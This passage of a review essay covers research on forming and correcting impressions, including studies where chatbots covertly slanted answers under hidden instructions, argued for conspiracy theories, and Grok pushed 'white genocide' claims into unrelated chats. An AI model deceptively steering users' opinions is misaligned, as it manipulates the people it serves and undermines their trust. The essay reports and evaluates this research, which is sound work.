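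Reversing a preference proved harder. In the third experiment, 48 Yale students learned about the groups from both the story and the word pairings. The experimenter then told half of them that a programming error had swapped the descriptions, and asked them to redo the tests with that in mind. These students reversed their ratings of the groups, but their implicit preference still favoured the group they had first read good things about. That preference shrank slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

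The fourth experiment used new evidence rather than an alleged mix-up, which is close to a retraction. After 48 German students had read the original story, a third of them read a longer sequel in which the aggressors overthrew their dictatorship and tried to make amends, while their former victims turned to terrorism. Another third read a short explanation of how the groups might have changed places and were told to suppose that this had happened. The rest read about local plants and animals. Ratings reversed among students who read the sequel or supposed the change, but implicit preferences didn't. The sequel had no detectable effect on implicit preferences. Supposing the change weakened them more than reading about plants and animals did, though final scores didn't differ significantly among the three sets of students.

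Gregg and colleagues conclude that people acquire implicit preferences easily and lose them with difficulty. That is a reasonable summary of their results, but each condition in the fourth experiment had only 16 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of the sequel. They also acknowledge that ratings and reaction times are on different scales, so it isn't possible to directly compare how far each moved.

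Implicit preferences should not necessarily have reversed, either. The rating scales asked students what they now thought of the groups, and the answer was clear from the sequel. But with one story in favour of each group, the simple weighted average from the updating model would be roughly neutral. By that standard, the sequel should have reduced the implicit preference without reversing it, so the surprising finding is that it didn't reduce it.

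### Who revises, and after what kind of evidence

Wyer repeated the fourth experiment with a final sample of 76 students. Ratings again reversed, but the implicit preference for the original victims was less persistent than before. The sequel reduced this preference, measured as a difference in reaction time, from 130 to 58 milliseconds.

Two more experiments, with 108 students in a laboratory and 194 people online, used a similar alleged mix-up. Participants learned that the story had given the groups the wrong names. Half of them then reread it with the names swapped before taking the tests again. A positive number in the table means people still favoured the group that the first story presented as victims.

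| What participants learned next | Setting | Before (ms) | After (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequel in which the groups changed | Laboratory | 130 | 58 |
| The names were wrong | Laboratory | 135 | 40 |
| The names were wrong, and they reread the story | Laboratory | 146 | −30 |
| The names were wrong | Online | 51 | 16 |
| The names were wrong, and they reread the story | Online | 43 | −47 |

Rereading the story roughly doubled the change. It reversed the preference online, but in the laboratory the final preference was too small to distinguish from no preference. Wyer attributes this to people revising an implicit evaluation when they think through the original evidence again. That is plausible, but rereaders also got a second full account of which group was good and which was bad, so the extra evidence alone could explain some of the difference.

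Wyer also expected people with a high need for structure to revise their impressions less. They formed stronger implicit preferences than other people, and their preferences were still stronger after the sequel. But there was no sign that these preferences fell by less, so they seem to have ended stronger because they started stronger. These people also tended to revise their ratings more than others did. People who like quick answers may therefore, because of that liking, adopt the latest answer as readily as the first.

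Implicit preferences may also be hard to change because they build up gradually, each time people encounter the target together with something good or bad. In *Of Two Minds*, Rydell and colleagues (2006) had participants read about a person's behaviour while words flashed up too briefly for them to notice. The words were negative when the behaviour was good and positive when it was bad, and partway through the researchers switched both. Explicit evaluations followed the behaviour, while implicit evaluations followed the words. If implicit evaluations depend on repeated pairings like these, we wouldn't expect one sequel to change them much. But we also wouldn't expect a single instruction to suppose something to create them, as it did in the first experiment by Gregg and colleagues.

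Later experiments found that a single fact can reverse an impression if it seems to reveal what someone is like. Kurdi and Banaji describe a 2015 experiment in which Cone and Ferguson gave people dozens of statements about a stranger, which created a positive implicit evaluation. Participants then learned that the stranger had mutilated a small, defenceless animal, and their implicit evaluation became negative. Follow-up studies found that such facts changed evaluations more when people believed them and thought they revealed the person's character.

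New facts can also reverse a bad first impression. In a study by Mann and Ferguson, participants read about Francis West, a man who broke into his neighbours' homes and took "precious things". They then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. This often completely reversed their implicit evaluation of him, even though the explanation was far shorter than the original story. SPSP's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, an article on this research, reports that implicit evaluations changed much less when the new details didn't change the meaning of the old ones. This fits Asch's idea about meaning, except that here the later information changed how people understood the earlier information.

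*The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* found that, overall, revised implicit impressions could persist for weeks or months after people learned something believable and revealing about someone. One study tested 375 participants' impressions of people they had never heard of, and another tested 341 participants' impressions of familiar people.

Banaji, who worked on the 2006 experiments, has since moved towards this view. She and Kurdi write that there is overwhelming evidence that people can rapidly revise their implicit evaluations of new individuals. But most corrections outside the laboratory are less dramatic than a burning house. Someone who learns from a chatbot that Keller is good with money might later read that one of her budgets overran, which is relevant but not very revealing.

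People's impressions of an individual can also depend on their existing beliefs about that person's social group, and it is unclear whether these beliefs or facts about the individual usually have more influence. In one study that Kurdi and Banaji review, participants learned that a particular woman was a doctor and a particular man was a nurse. Their automatic associations shifted, but they still linked the woman with nursing and the man with medicine. In some other studies people relied entirely on the group, and in others they relied entirely on the facts about the individual.

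### Whether implicit evaluations affect what people do

If the ratings in these experiments are a good guide to behaviour, people who saw convincing new evidence changed their minds. A lingering implicit preference matters only if it affects what they do, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

Gregg and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis in which the IAT predicted behaviour almost as well as self-reports did overall, and better in studies of stereotyping and prejudice. But Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, found no correlation between IAT scores and self-reported attitudes, and found that self-reported attitudes, not IAT scores, predicted behaviour. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* (2021) argues that common mistakes in the field, including some by its own authors, have made it harder to know what a change in an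 implicit evaluation means and when it affects behaviour.

The two kinds of evaluation may guide different behaviour, which would reconcile these findings. Olson and Fazio (2009) describe a model in which people act on their first reaction when they lack the time or motivation to think, and can overrule it when they have both. Someone might then choose a brand they no longer trust from a crowded shelf, but reject it when comparing products at home. Ryan and Krupnikov, in *Split Feelings*, likewise write that implicit and explicit attitudes appear to have separate effects on political behaviour, though they add that little is known about whether different things change them.

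People often have time to think before making a decision about an unfamiliar person, product or organisation. They can usually reread the label before they buy a supplement, or check a candidate's record before they vote. For such decisions, explicit ratings are probably the better guide. But a voter who reaches the council race at the bottom of a long ballot may have little more to go on than a vague feeling about Keller's name.

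### New impressions and old convictions

The experiments by Gregg and colleagues compare how hard it is to form an impression with how hard it is to undo it. The correction claim compares how hard it is to undo opinions of unfamiliar and familiar targets. Suppose one message gives a voter a good impression of Keller, and removing it takes two equally strong messages. The same voter's views on immigration come from hundreds of messages over twenty years, and cancelling them might take 50 opposing ones. The impression of Keller would then be twice as hard to remove as it was to form, but still 25 times easier to remove than the views on immigration.

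Research on attitude strength suggests that first impressions are usually weak, because people are unlikely to feel certain or know much about someone or something they have just encountered. Experiments by Gregg and colleagues and by Wyer support this. In every one that tried to reverse a new preference, participants' average explicit ratings switched sides once they had a reason to change them. People rarely change long-held political opinions so completely after one story.

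The evidence on established implicit evaluations is more mixed. Gregg and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people read a science-fiction story about a world where flowers were radioactive and insects were good to eat. The story weakened their implicit preference for flowers without reversing it. *Hooked on a feeling* reports that messages can also change implicit evaluations of smoking, and that emotional messages work better than factual ones. So it isn't clear that established implicit evaluations are harder to shift than new ones.

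Implicit evaluations of real social groups might be easier to shift than those of newly met targets. Gregg and colleagues suggest that most people have both good and bad associations with a real group, so a message can improve their reaction by bringing the good ones to mind. Associations with a newly met target are more likely to all point the same way. If everything a voter has heard about Keller is bad, there are no good associations for a new message to bring to mind. This is the strongest argument in this research for the correction claim, but it applies only to implicit evaluations. Gregg and colleagues also point out that such shifts may be temporary, with people returning to their usual view once the reminder fades. The message would then have changed what people had in mind during the test, but not their attitude.

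## What remains after a false claim is corrected

Information can still shape someone's judgement after they have accepted that it was false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Suppose a voter reads in a chatbot's answer that someone once sued Maria Keller for fraud, and later reads in a newspaper that there was no lawsuit. The correction takes away evidence instead of adding more to weigh, so the voter should return to their earlier opinion of her, but people often go only part of the way.

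Classic experiments on the effect use a story about a warehouse fire. People first read that someone had stored flammable materials carelessly, and later read that this was wrong. When researchers ask why the fire spread so quickly, many people still mention the materials. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) write in *Did he or didn't he?* that retractions reduce the influence of false information but rarely remove it. They tested whether the same is true of opinions about people.

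Measuring what remains takes three groups. One never sees the false claim, one sees it, and one sees it followed by a retraction.

share remaining = (retracted − never told) / (not retracted − never told)

Suppose voters who never hear about the lawsuit rate Keller at 50, voters who hear about it rate her at 30, and voters who also hear the retraction rate her at 46. The residual effect is 4 points, or 20% of the original 20-point drop.

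It can be reasonable to let a corrected claim keep some influence. A voter who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the newspaper's correction is wrong has good reason to let the claim keep about a fifth of its original effect. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) note in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* that, in an earlier experiment on causes of events, retracted claims continued to influence people much more if they said they didn't believe the retraction. If people have reason to doubt a retraction, an experiment can't show that they are wrong to keep using the claim.

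### Why a retracted claim might linger

Swire-Thompson (2022) describes two usual explanations, both based on memory. The simpler one is that people fail to remember the correction. A voter might remember the lawsuit on election day but forget that it never happened. In one experiment that supports this, people believed false information less when they remembered the correction.

The other explanation is that people can't fit the correction into their understanding of what happened. Without the flammable materials, the warehouse fire has no known cause, and people may prefer a complete but wrong account to one with a gap in it. Telling them about another cause, such as arson, can eliminate the effect. This explanation seems less relevant to most claims about people. A voter can make sense of Keller's career without the lawsuit, unless it had explained something else, such as why she left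 the bus company.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, propose a third explanation, in which a vivid story shifts the reader's prior. A glowing account of an unknown company reminds readers of other good companies, so they start to expect more of companies in general. When they learn the account was false, they discard it, but they don't notice that their expectations have also changed.

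In the updating model, this could leave part of a false claim's effect in place after a retraction. In the earlier example, a message at 80 moved a voter's rating of Keller from 50 to 65, and a retraction that the voter fully believed returned it to 50. If the message were a vivid story that also raised the voter's prior to 54, the rating would move to 67, and the retraction would return it only to 54, because the voter would discard the message but keep the raised prior.

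### False accusations against strangers

Researchers disagree about whether the continued influence effect extends to opinions of unknown people. In *Do False Allegations Persist?*, Ecker and Rodricks (2020) gave participants mostly neutral examples of a fictitious university student's behaviour. Some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of those later read a retraction. The retracted claim had no detectable effect on how they rated his character or predicted his behaviour, even when his name suggested a cultural background stereotypically associated with domestic violence. There was a tentative sign of an effect on how they rated his face, a more indirect measure.

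Mickelberg's team published four similar experiments in 2024. A claim that fits with other information might be harder to give up, so they added a detail that fitted the accusation, such as a visit to the vet when a man was accused of kicking his dog. They still found no continued influence. But participants rated the man repeatedly as they read, which may have drawn their attention to the latest item, the retraction.

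Mickelberg and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, with about 300 Americans in each, and asked for ratings only at the end. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John. The thirteenth was the accusation (or a neutral statement in the control group), and the nineteenth was the retraction. The table shows how the accusation changed John's likeability, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the control group.

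| False claim | Not retracted | Retracted | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| John had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 | 20% |
| John kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 | 21% |
| John cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | −0.69 | +0.08 | None |

Of the three experiments, only the one about the dog produced a residual effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the dog and affair results are more alike than this suggests, because about a fifth of the initial damage remained in each. The accusation about the dog did twice as much damage to begin with, so the remaining effect was easier to detect.

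The tree experiment showed no residual effect. Across the three experiments, the average residual effect was −0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09, which is inconclusive. Further tests in the affair and tree experiments couldn't rule out a small effect either. Participants also answered questions about what John had done, such as how his dog might have hurt its head. Measured by these answers, the retracted claims kept 6% of their influence in the affair experiment, 12% in the dog experiment and almost none in the tree experiment.

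Cohen and colleagues found a much clearer effect with fictional politicians. In two experiments, with final samples of 437 and 517 Americans, participants read short biographies of 27 candidates for the Senate, the House of Representatives or a governorship. They then saw two mock social media posts about each candidate. For nine candidates, the first post made an accusation and the second refuted it. For another nine, the accusation was not refuted, and for the last nine, both posts were harmless. The researchers based the accusations, which included bribery and sexual harassment, on false claims about real politicians.

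Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those nobody had accused, both immediately and about half an hour later. In the second experiment, 402 people returned after two days, and the difference remained. When participants had to choose between a cleared candidate and one who had never been accused, they also tended to avoid the cleared one.

The immediate effect was 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. These figures aren't comparable with most others in persuasion research, because the standard deviation here measures how much the gap in ratings between cleared and never-accused candidates varied between participants. The effect is easier to interpret as a proportion. After adjusting for initial ratings, a refuted accusation lowered immediate ratings by about a quarter as much as an unrefuted one.

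Half an hour later, refuted accusations had about 40% as much effect as unrefuted ones, and the figure was similar after two days. This was because the damage from unrefuted accusations faded faster than the damage that remained after a refutation. Both effects were much smaller by then. Researchers could therefore conclude that the corrections became less effective over time if they looked only at the percentage, or that the problem was going away if they looked only at the ratings.

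Forgetting the refutation can't fully explain these results, because the effect on ratings remained when the analysis included only candidates whose posts the participant had later recognised correctly. After two days, though, people recognised accusations better than comparable harmless posts, and they had no such advantage for refutations.

The political scientist Emily Thorson reported a similar effect in 2016 under the name "belief echoes". People in Thorson's experiments read that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. Those who then read a correction still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the allegation. Later researchers describe the effect's limits differently. Mickelberg and colleagues report that it appeared only when the candidate belonged to the opposing party, while Cohen and colleagues write that it may disappear when people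 judge a candidate from their own party after thinking it through.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify the one that matters.

| Work | Person judged | Other information | When people gave ratings | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecker and Rodricks | One student | Mostly neutral behaviour | At the end | None in character ratings |
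| Mickelberg's team, 2024 | One man | 26 other statements | Repeatedly | None in four experiments |
| Mickelberg and colleagues, 2025 | One man | 26 other statements | At the end | Clear in one of three experiments |
| Cohen and colleagues | 27 candidates | A short biography | After both posts, and again later | Clear in both experiments |

Repeated ratings are at most part of the explanation. The accusation about the dog left no detectable effect in 2024, when people rated John as they went along, but it did leave one in 2025, when they rated him once, as we would expect if repeated ratings hide the effect. But the claims about the student, the affair and the tree left no clear effect even though people rated each man only at the end.

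Statistical power probably explains more. Each of Mickelberg's groups in 2025 had about 100 people, who judged one man each, so differences in how generously people rate added a lot of noise. Each of Cohen's experiments had over 400 participants, who each judged nine cleared candidates and nine who had never been accused. Comparing each person's ratings of the two sets of candidates removes much of that noise. If a retracted accusation typically keeps about a fifth of its effect, small experiments on one man should often miss it, while experiments like Cohen's should find it nearly every time. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small.

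The amount of other information could also matter. In the updating model, each message has less effect when it is averaged with many others. The accusation against John was one of 27 statements, while the accusation against a candidate was one of two posts after a short biography. Someone who first hears of a person from a chatbot is probably closer to Cohen's participants, because they may learn only two or three things about that person. Cohen's participants also had many more people to keep track of, and may have given each refutation less attention.

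Part of the residual effect may reflect doubt about the correction itself. Mickelberg's participants saw the word "RETRACTION" followed by a flat statement that John had not done it. The experimenters had told them that the examples of John's behaviour came from four of his acquaintances, so they may have doubted both the accusation and the retraction. Cohen's refutations looked like posts from reputable news organisations and explained how a misunderstanding or fabrication had led to the accusation. Such an explanation is good practice and leaves no gap in the story for the accusation to fill, but people who have seen real politicians deny real scandals may reasonably keep some doubt.

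The type of accusation is harder to assess. Facts that reveal character have large effects on impressions, and kicking a dog may seem to reveal more about a man's character than felling a tree does. But slapping a girlfriend would seem to reveal at least as much as kicking a dog, and that claim had no lasting effect on ratings of the student's character.

Mickelberg and colleagues also point to group membership. In another of their studies, from 2024, a hospital patient's diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to harm people's opinion of the patient after a clear retraction. The diagnosis may have fitted a stigma that people already held, just as an allegation of corruption fits what many voters believe about the other party. John belonged to no particular group, so people had no existing beliefs about a group to support the claim about him. However, the student's name suggested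 a relevant stereotype and made no difference, and Cohen's candidates gave few signs of their party.

If existing beliefs help a false claim survive, this counts against the correction claim, because people who already know the target have more beliefs that a false claim could fit. A voter who has distrusted a senator for years may hold on to a retracted story about the senator's finances more firmly than to a similar story about Keller.

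### A story about the wrong company

Musolff and colleagues made the retraction certain, so participants had no reason to doubt it. They asked 1,500 people recruited online to guess what percentage of analysts had rated each of four hypothetical companies good rather than bad. Participants knew that a computer had drawn each true percentage at random, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely (a uniform prior), so the best first guess was 50%. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of a $30 bonus.

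For each company, participants went through the same steps:

1. They saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. For two of the companies, they also got a story of several sentences explaining it, which might praise the exceptional leadership team, for example.
2. They made a first guess, knowing there was a 50% chance that the verdict was about a different company and therefore irrelevant.
3. They learned for certain whether it was relevant.
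4. They made a second guess.

Anyone who learned that the verdict was about a different company should have returned to 50%, with or without a story. Participants had no reason to doubt the retraction, since the experimenters controlled the facts. They also had to pass a comprehension test that included a question about ignoring irrelevant information.

The rules also determine how far a relevant verdict should have moved the guesses. A positive verdict is more likely for a company that many analysts like, so with a uniform prior it raises the best guess from 50% to two thirds, or by 16.7 percentage points. Participants who saw only a verdict and learned that it was relevant moved by the same amount on average, so they could evidently use the information well when it applied. The table shows how far the guesses moved from 50% in the direction of the verdict, in percentage points.

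| | Verdict only | Verdict with a story |
|---|---|---|
| First guess, relevance uncertain | 9.3 | 18.1 |
| Second guess, verdict relevant | 16.7 | 25.5 |
| Second guess, verdict irrelevant | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Irrelevant, as a share of the first guess | 14% | 23% |
| Irrelevant, as a share of relevant | 8% | 17% |

The story therefore left about three times as many points as the bare verdict, but only about twice as large a share of its initial effect, because it had also moved people further to begin with. The more useful baseline for calculating that share depends on how people treat the original message. Participants' first guesses already allowed for the chance that the verdict was irrelevant. Someone who simply trusts a chatbot's answer doesn't allow for this, so a relevant verdict is a more appropriate baseline for them, and it gives the smaller figures of 8% and 17%.

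Half of the participants read the verdicts and stories, and half watched an AI-generated animated analyst deliver them. After the correction, irrelevant stories still had an effect of 3.3 points in text and 5.2 points on video. Adding a story to a verdict also increased the effect more on video than in text, but that difference could be due to chance.

Neither forgetting nor a gap in an explanation accounts for these results well. Participants made their second guess moments after learning that the verdict was irrelevant. Stories still had a larger remaining effect than bare verdicts in a follow-up experiment that put the notice on the same screen as the guess, and in another that made participants confirm they had read it. A further 1,000 people learned, before they saw the information, that it was about another company. Stories still moved them by 3.5 points, and bare verdicts by 0.5. These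 people had nothing to retract, because they had never had a reason to use the story.

Musolff and colleagues think stories have this effect because they lead people to imagine the company. In another experiment, participants recorded themselves describing each company after learning that the verdict was irrelevant. Software rated the emotional tone of their voices as more positive after a positive verdict than after a negative one, and the gap was about twice as large when the verdict had come with a story. Participants also reported picturing the company more vividly after a story and were slightly more confident in their guesses, even though the guesses were worse.

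Musolff and colleagues also tested neutral stories, which described things such as the company's offices and how it charged its clients, without praise or criticism. After the retraction, an effect of 1.7 points remained, compared with 0.8 for a bare verdict, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the lasting effect comes from the evaluative content. That is likely, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to 2.4 points, so the neutral stories could have added nearly as much as the evaluative stories in the main experiment, which added 2.4 points in text.

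Most of the average effect came from a minority of people. In two of the follow-up experiments, participants said at the end whether they had used the irrelevant story. Among the 28% who said they had, guesses moved by 10.8 points, compared with 1.0 point among those who said they hadn't. Musolff and colleagues suggest that people in the first group noticed the story's influence but couldn't undo it. Some of them may not have tried, perhaps because they thought a story about one company was a reasonable clue about another. The small effect among people who denied using the story is better evidence that a retracted story can influence people without their noticing.

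The experiment is a good test of whether a retraction can fully undo a first opinion, because these companies are about as unfamiliar as a target can be and the participants' prior was explicit. On average, the retraction undid more than three quarters of the first opinion, but not all of it.

### When one chatbot corrects another

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines correction after AI persuasion. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory.

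The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. These participants then read that the AI might have used false information, and talked to another chatbot, which rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

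This is encouraging, and Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the persuasion. But besides retracting false claims, the second conversation gave people reasons to doubt the theory, and that alone can lower belief. People who had only a conversation arguing against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second.

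The experiments had no group that received the corrective conversation without the false one before it, which is the comparison needed to measure a residual effect. The closest substitute, people who heard only the case against the theory, ended up about 6 points lower than the corrected group in the first experiment and about 10 points lower in the second. Part of the original persuasion may therefore have survived. The gap could also be due to different instructions, because the chatbot in the comparison group had to make the best possible case against the whole theory, while the correcting chatbot only had to rebut particular claims.

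The correction was also unusually thorough. It came immediately, dealt with each person's own conversation, and let them reply. Few people who get a misleading answer from a chatbot will receive such a correction. In the eBook study, readers learned which books the chatbot had been promoting, but most of those who had kept their book didn't change their mind. Costello's participants also gave their final rating straight after the correction, so the study doesn't show whether the false case regained any influence later.

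Retractions can also only withdraw claims that are false. An automated fact-check rated just 26.5% of the first chatbot's supporting claims as clearly false. In the third experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, and the false share fell to 5.9%. It sometimes argued against the theory instead, but belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Similarly, a chatbot could accurately tell a voter that someone had sued Keller without adding that the court threw out the case. There would be no false statement to retract, and the voter would need the missing fact.

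The fourth experiment used models from four companies. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when told to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Corrections again reversed the effect of the false case. This time, people who had heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation, which didn't undo what they had learned.

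People can be unsure about a claim even when they know its subject well. Participants chose the theories themselves and had to explain why they partly believed and partly doubted them. Common subjects included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who rates a theory about Kennedy's death at 50 may have watched several documentaries about it, while someone who rates Keller at 50 may have no idea who she is. The participants also rated whether a claim was true, which measures belief rather than attitude.

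### Familiar and unfamiliar targets

None of the experiments reviewed here retracted the same kind of claim about both a familiar and an unfamiliar target and compared how much of its effect on opinion remained. Nearly all of them used invented people, companies or events, such as the warehouse fire. They show that part of a new opinion can remain after a retraction, usually a quarter or less when people give their ratings straight away. They don't show whether more or less of an old opinion would remain.

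The explanations for continued influence suggest different answers. If a story shifts the prior, opinions about unfamiliar targets should be harder to correct, because people have no earlier opinion to return to. Musolff and colleagues assume in their model that people can't restore their original prior, perhaps because they no longer remember it. This is much more plausible for someone who had no opinion of Keller until a chatbot described her than for someone who has known her for ten years and can recall what they thought of her last week.

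If false claims survive because people forget the correction, whether they last longer for familiar or unfamiliar targets may depend on publicity. Journalists may repeat a correction about a famous senator for weeks, whereas a correction about a council candidate might appear once, and many people who saw the original claim will miss it. But a famous person's opponents may also keep repeating the false claim. If false claims survive because they fit what people already believe, claims about familiar targets should be harder to correct, at least among people who already dislike those targets.

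The existing figures don't show whether familiarity affects how much of a false claim's influence remains after correction, because the corrections also differed in length. Cohen's candidates were unfamiliar, and the correction was one short post in their defence. Costello's conspiracy theories were mostly well known, and people who had heard a false case for one then had a whole conversation about what was wrong with it.

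## How people meet unfamiliar targets through AI in daily life

In most persuasion experiments, people discuss rail policy or an investment fund with a chatbot because researchers pay them to. In daily life, they mostly use chatbots for help with work, homework and household problems, and a chatbot can affect their opinion of something only if that subject comes up. A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that this makes AI far less persuasive than laboratory results imply, at least on political issues.

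### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe a chatbot app they built for registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the app. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups and paid them $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

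The 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. Eight weeks later, one of those two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view, while everyone else had a chat about autumn.

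The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. Few elected officials talk about it, so many Americans probably don't have a settled view. It also relates to jobs, money and automation, which gave the chatbot more openings than abortion or immigration would have.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was only just distinguishable from zero. One direct conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If we count support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the direct conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The stealth persuasion changed it by 1 point, which could be chance.

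After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's app, but 40% of the stealth group still hadn't seen it mentioned by the end.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap, though. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have the chatbot argue its assigned side to them. If only those people were affected, their views moved by about 0.07 standard deviations. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the average effect, but only to a fifth of the effect of one direct conversation.

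Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the messages. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the direct chat. Many people had also seen the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who got the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, although this group wasn't chosen at random.

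Even with this restrained approach, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say the app seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### Whether unsettled opinions moved further

Velez and colleagues found that the stealth effect did not vary with how strong people's opinions were at the start, which seems to count against the movement claim. But they measured strength as distance from the midpoint of the scale, which captures how extreme an opinion is rather than how strongly someone holds it.

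The result is also too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The estimated effect fell by 0.007 standard deviations for each point of distance from the middle, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.06 to a rise of about 0.05. The ends of a five-point scale are two points from the middle, so people in the middle could have moved about 0.12 standard deviations further than people at the ends, more than three times the average effect.

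The direct conversation offers slightly more support for the movement claim. Its effect was smaller by 0.078 standard deviations for each point between a person's initial view and the middle of the scale. Limited room on the scale can't explain this, because the chatbot argued against people's existing views, so those at the ends had the most room to move. But the difference was no longer reliable when the researchers left out people who had started neutral, who were only about 7% of participants.

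This is good evidence that brief, unrequested political arguments do little, but weak evidence about whether familiarity matters. Most participants leaned one way on basic income before the treatment began, and all of them had some prior impression of it, whereas a voter might have none of Maria Keller.

### Little sign of AI persuasion outside studies

Other writers had already doubted that laboratory effects would carry over to daily life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen's team that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect, given that AI can write arguments almost for free.

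Tadepalli (2026) argues more strongly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use a persuader better than the best humans, there should be signs of it working. Tadepalli finds none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage probably doesn't extend to the real world, but adds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

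In large political campaigns, the lack of visible effects is informative because journalists, pollsters and rival parties are all looking for them. A chatbot that forces a subject into unrelated conversations is also easy to notice. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments.

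The same lack of reported effects is much weaker evidence for small targets, because nobody runs a weekly poll on a town's council candidates or a new brand of sleeping tablet. If chatbots had given a few hundred voters a poor impression of Keller, the only trace might be a slightly worse result for her, which would have many other possible explanations.

### When the user brings up the subject

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a supplement works, or what patients think of a particular surgeon, is already paying attention to the target. The chatbot therefore avoids both of the main weaknesses of the stealth treatment: it doesn't have to wait for an opening, and it can reply with several paragraphs on the target instead of one sentence in a conversation about something else.

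A slanted answer may also be harder to notice when someone has asked for a recommendation, such as which of two supplements to buy, because they expect the answer to favour one option. People in the stealth group, by contrast, had reason to wonder why a chat about household budgeting had turned to basic income. In the eBook study, an unlabelled chatbot actively steered some readers, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

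Velez and colleagues ran a pilot that comes closer to this situation. During the four weeks before the main experiment, they gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot. The researchers used hidden instructions to direct the chatbot to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and to look for supporting sources. They directed it to give other participants a balanced account.

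| Treatment | How the subject came up | Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income, eight weeks of brief arguments | The chatbot raised it when it could | No persuasion | 0.034 |
| Social media, hidden slant | Participants raised it as a task | Balanced account | 0.17 |
| Basic income, one direct conversation | The researchers set it | Chat about autumn | 0.36 |

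The hidden slant in the pilot had about five times the effect of the stealth persuasion about basic income. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two subjects differ and the researchers hadn't registered the pilot in advance. The effect also faded, from 0.17 standard deviations during the pilot to 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the end of the study, which was indistinguishable from zero. Still, the pilot suggests that a slant people don't know about can work reasonably well once they are discussing the subject anyway, even a subject as familiar as social media.

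The rarity of these conversations also matters less for some targets than for others, because a tiny share of all chatbot use can account for a large share of one firm's first impressions. Suppose 5,000 people vote in Keller's town, 200 of them ask a chatbot about her, and the answers lower their ratings of her by 10 points. Her average rating among all voters falls by only 0.4 points. But if 200 people ask about a local roofing company before choosing a roofer, they may be most of its potential customers that month, and the same effect would lower its rating by the full 10 points among them.

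### What people ask about

More people can now ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar person, product or organisation. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, a Pew survey in June 2026 found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten use them to search for information. These figures cover every kind of search, so they show how many people could look up an unfamiliar target this way but don't measure how many actually do.

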